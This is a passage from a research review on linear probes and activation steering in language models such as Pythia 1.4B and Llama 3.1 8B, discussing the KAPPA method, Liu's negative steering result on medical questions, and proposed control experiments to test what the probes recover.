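At training step 8,000, an edit could make Pythia 1.4B output the right word on four out of five errors, but only if the researchers supplied that word. Using the probe's choice instead fixed far fewer errors and spoiled some correct answers, so overall accuracy fell from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. The model could therefore be steered to the right answer well before a probe could reliably identify it. Even for the repairs made late in training, Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the unedited model may not use the direction along which they changed the hidden state.

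A signal that predicts errors may not help correct them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long written reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering configurations reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. In the three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of answers but spoiled more than it corrected.

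Liu attributes this to overlap between the failure signal and directions that the model needs for the task. A simpler obstacle is that the probe detects a kind of failure, not which option is right, so a fixed push away from failure doesn't steer the model toward any particular letter. The result therefore doesn't contradict KAPPA, whose knowledge probe predicts a specific option.

### Experiments that could test the claim

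Researchers could test what KAPPA recovers by changing only where the knowledge scores come from. They would need to scale each set of scores to the same size so that the edits are equally strong.

| Source of the scores | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The correct answers | How accurate the edit could make the model with a perfect probe |
| A random option on each question | How often the output follows the edit when it carries no information |
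| A classifier trained on the option texts alone | How much of the gain the wording of the options can produce |
| A probe on another model of similar accuracy | How much of the gain needs anything specific to the edited model |

The third test matters most for TruthfulQA, where a classifier can find most of the right answers without the questions. If that classifier's scores also raised Llama's accuracy to about 73 percent, KAPPA's gain there would not be evidence that Llama had known the answers.

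For the fourth test, researchers could run the second model on the same prompts and use its probe's scores directly, or they could transfer the probe itself between the models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred truthfulness and sentiment probes using a linear map between two models' hidden states, fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance, so much of what they detect is not specific to one model.

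None of these tests would show whether the unedited model uses the information that the knowledge probe reads. To test that, researchers would have to edit the knowledge scores instead of the prediction scores. On the metals question, they could change the state so that the knowledge probe favours zinc instead of mercury, while keeping the prediction probe's scores fixed. The formula for KAPPA gives the smallest such edit if W_P is replaced by a matrix containing the rows of both probes. If the output then moved toward zinc more often than after random edits of the same size, later layers would be using the directions that the knowledge probe reads. If nothing changed, the probe would be reading information that later layers do not use, and KAPPA would be adding a connection between that information and the output that the model lacks.
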